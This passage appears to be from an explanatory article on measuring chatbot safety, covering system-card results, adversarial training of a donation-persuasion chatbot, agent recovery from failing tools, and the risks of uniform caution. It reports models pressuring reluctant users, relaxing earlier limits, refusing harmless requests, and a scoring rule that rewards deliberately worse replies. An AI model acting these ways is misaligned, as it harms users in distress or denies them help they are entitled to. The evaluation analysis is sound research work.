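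OpenAI repeats its warning that error rates on its hard sets do not represent average traffic. It also notes that its fixed set of jailbreak prompts was bound to give older models bad scores, because attackers had designed those prompts to defeat them. Chatbot G had the same problem with a set made from its own failures. The problem may also affect the mental-health sets, which target earlier models' weaknesses too. On one of these sets, OpenAI reported that the score rose from 0.273 to 0.926 between the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5. A gain that large is probably real, but a set made from other models' failures might have shown a smaller one.

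OpenAI also tested coding agents under conditions closer to ordinary use, simulating Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 tasks from its employees' work. It found about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as with Sol. A random sample of real chatbot conversations would similarly help a developer estimate h.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, scores each conversation as a whole. Policy experts specify a simulated user's character, goals and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 plays the user. A conversation passes only if the model behaves appropriately throughout, so good replies can't offset a bad one.

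Anthropic gives margins of error for many of these results. In child-safety conversations, the model passed 84% (± 6 points) without a system prompt and 100% with the system prompt of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A new test on influence operations, such as networks of fake online citizens, has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. Ten runs per scenario are enough to start distinguishing scenarios the model always fails from those it fails occasionally. But if 60% of the variance lay between scenarios, the 160 conversations would measure the average only as precisely as about 25 independent ones.

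Anthropic's experts also read transcripts and found that the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted and sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in the conversation. These problems would be difficult to see in a pass rate.

A developer may release a model with a known weakness and deal with it outside the model. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it reported some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with them by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, and said it was working on the training for future models.

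Changing claude.ai's system prompt is faster than retraining, but it protects only claude.ai users. Other companies build Anthropic's models into their own products and write their own system prompts, and Anthropic encourages them to add safeguards. A sharp failure could disappear from the claude.ai results and still reach the users of a companion app. Those companies need results from tests without claude.ai's system prompt or, better still, from tests of their own products.

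### Training against difficult users

Developers can also try to remove the weakness in training. Chatbots sometimes learn by practising on simulated users, and if those users give in easily, the chatbot may learn habits that work only on them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Training Against Soft Users*, had the chatbot and the simulated user train against each other. In their main task, the chatbot tries to persuade the user to donate to the charity Save the Children. The rewards for each turn are

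chatbot's reward = progress − 0.25 × error in reading the user

user's reward = −progress + 0.5 × rationality

Progress measures how far the user has moved from their starting point towards wanting to donate. A separate model estimates this from the conversation by describing what the user believes, wants and intends, and by rating things like receptiveness. Rationality is 1 if a judge considers the user's reply reasonable for someone in that state of mind, and −1 if not. This term is meant to stop the simulated user from refusing everything.

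In the other three tasks (emotional support, empathetic listening and haggling over prices), Liu and colleagues set the weight on rationality to zero. The simulated user therefore got no direct reward for being reasonable, although a penalty discouraged it from drifting far from a model trained on human conversations.

The table shows how often a small model, Qwen3-4B, got a donation in 99 test conversations. The soft user imitates people from recorded conversations, and the hard user has learned to resist.

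| Training | Soft user | Hard user | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human conversations | 61.6% | 57.6% | 4.0 |
| Planning, without adversarial training | 67.7% | 61.6% | 6.1 |
| Adversarial training | 85.9% | 78.8% | 7.1 |

Adversarial training gave the best results with both the hard user and the soft one, so it did not visibly hurt performance with easy users. Compared with imitation, it added 21 points with the hard user and 24 with the soft one, so it did not close the gap between them. An evaluator who looked only at that gap would have ranked the adversarially trained version last, even though it performed best with both users.

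The 95% interval for the 21-point gain runs from 9 to 33 points. Liu and colleagues calculated it by resampling the 99 conversations, and they note that it does not cover variation between training runs. That variation could be large with a hard user, as it was in D'Amour and colleagues' stress test. The comparison also favours adversarial training because only that version had practised against opponents like the hard user.

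The trained chatbot still failed to persuade the hard user in 21 of the 99 conversations. Liu and colleagues found financial constraints in eight of these failures and repeated pressure from the chatbot in ten, with some overlap. If someone can't afford to donate, a refusal is arguably the right result and the chatbot's mistake is pressuring them. But the success rate counts the refusal as a failure, and would count giving in to the pressure as a success. Training on that score could teach a chatbot to push reluctant people harder, which would be dangerous in a conversation with someone in distress.

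The scoring rule mattered in the emotional tasks too. In emotional support, where a user who felt "somewhat better" counted as a success, the adversarially trained model succeeded 99% of the time with the soft user and 100% with the hard one. In empathetic listening, where the problem had to be fully resolved, the same method succeeded 9% of the time with the soft user and 7% with the hard one. Neither result is strong evidence of how a model trained this way would handle a real person in distress, and Liu and colleagues did not test it on real users.

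### Training agents to recover

Tool-using agents face a different difficulty when the software they depend on breaks. *BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on ten sets of tasks, mostly in customer service. Each tool call had a 40% chance of going wrong, up to a limit for each task. Some faulty calls returned an error, such as a timeout, and others returned data that looked normal but was incomplete, out of date or false.

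Scores fell in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set, by 1.8 to 46.7 points. The exception was a 6-point gain on a set of only 50 tasks, which Chen and colleagues attribute to noise. Several of the smallest falls could also be noise. Chen and colleagues describe the setting as an intentionally severe stress test.

They then tried two remedies on Qwen3-4B. The first added a memory to the prompt, a text that lists alternative tools, rules for retrying, and how often agents have recovered from each kind of error. The second was reinforcement learning, which rewarded successful behaviour on tasks where the agent had to retry, switch tools or recognise that no tool would work. The table shows success rates on 402 retail tasks held out from training.

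| Version | Working tools | Failing tools |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.3% | 20.1% |
| With memory | 65.3% | 36.9% |
| With training | 64.5% | 26.4% |
| With both | 63.9% | 40.8% |

Together, the remedies closed nearly half of the performance gap between working and failing tools. Ordinary performance fell by 0.4 points, less than the variation between repeated evaluations. The two remedies also helped a larger model, Qwen3-8B, which gained about 8 points with failing tools.

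Most of the gain came from the memory, which doesn't change the model. The memory was also updated after each task using the benchmark's result for whether the agent had succeeded, which a live service might not have. Training alone carried over weakly to other areas, with gains of 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 on a general test of tool use. A developer who trains an agent on one kind of hard case shouldn't assume it will cope with others.

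### The risk of uniform caution

Chen and colleagues did not reward the agents for stopping when a task had become impossible, because the agents might have learned to give up too early. Rewarding chatbots for avoiding bad conversations carries a similar risk.

Suppose a chatbot answers every personal problem with a sentence of sympathy and the number of a hotline, and scores 45 each time. Its SD is 0 and its two worst scores average 45, compared with 31.1 and 11 for Chatbot B from the first example. The hotline chatbot does better on both measures, but eight of the ten users would get a reply that scores 45 instead of about 85. Only the mean, which is 45 for the hotline chatbot and 70 for Chatbot B, reflects this loss.

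Penalising the SD directly can make things worse still. Suppose developers train a chatbot to maximise

mean − λ × SD

where λ sets the size of the penalty. If λ is above about 1.9, B can improve its result by giving worse replies in its eight good conversations, without any change to the two failures. The worst-fifth average doesn't have this flaw, since lowering good scores can never raise it. It can still favour the hotline chatbot, so the mean needs some weight in training too.

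Anthropic's results show that extra caution can make a model refuse more harmless requests. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmless replies to 94.67% of harmful single messages and refused none of the harmless messages on sensitive subjects. On claude.ai, which uses a system prompt, the figures were 99.53% and 0.34%. The system prompt therefore prevented about five harmful replies per 100 harmful requests and added about one refusal per 300 harmless ones. If harmless sensitive requests outnumber harmful ones by more than 14 to 1, the added refusals outnumber the harmful replies prevented.

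That may still be a good trade, because a needless refusal usually does much less damage than a harmful reply. But the benefit is smaller than it looks, because Anthropic deliberately graded replies to the harmful requests strictly. Many of the replies it counted as failures, such as advice on making a drug injection safer, discouraged drug use.

A chatbot can become safer without becoming more cautious. OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and is less likely to refuse harmless ones or add excessive caveats. Checking for caveats is important because measuring refusals alone would miss the hotline chatbot, which always replies.

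Evaluators can look for this problem by pairing each crisis scenario with one that sounds similar but involves no crisis, and scoring how helpful the chatbot is in both. Some scenarios should be ambiguous because, as Anthropic points out, a user's intent in conversations about suicide is often unclear, and the right response isn't always obvious. A chatbot that asks a good question may serve the user better than one that immediately gives a hotline number and ends the conversation.

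### What a test report should contain

Readers can weigh the average against the worst results for themselves if evaluators publish:

- the mean, with an interval that treats runs of the same scenario as related
- the between-scenario SD and the between-run SD, as separate figures
- the worst-fifth average, after a second judge has re-scored the lowest results and a random sample of the others
- the results at each level of difficulty, with an explanation of who set the levels and whether they had seen any scores
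- the failed cases, with transcripts where privacy allows, and the number of scenarios that the chatbot failed in every run
- the number of scenarios, the number of runs of each, and how many scenarios are variants of one another
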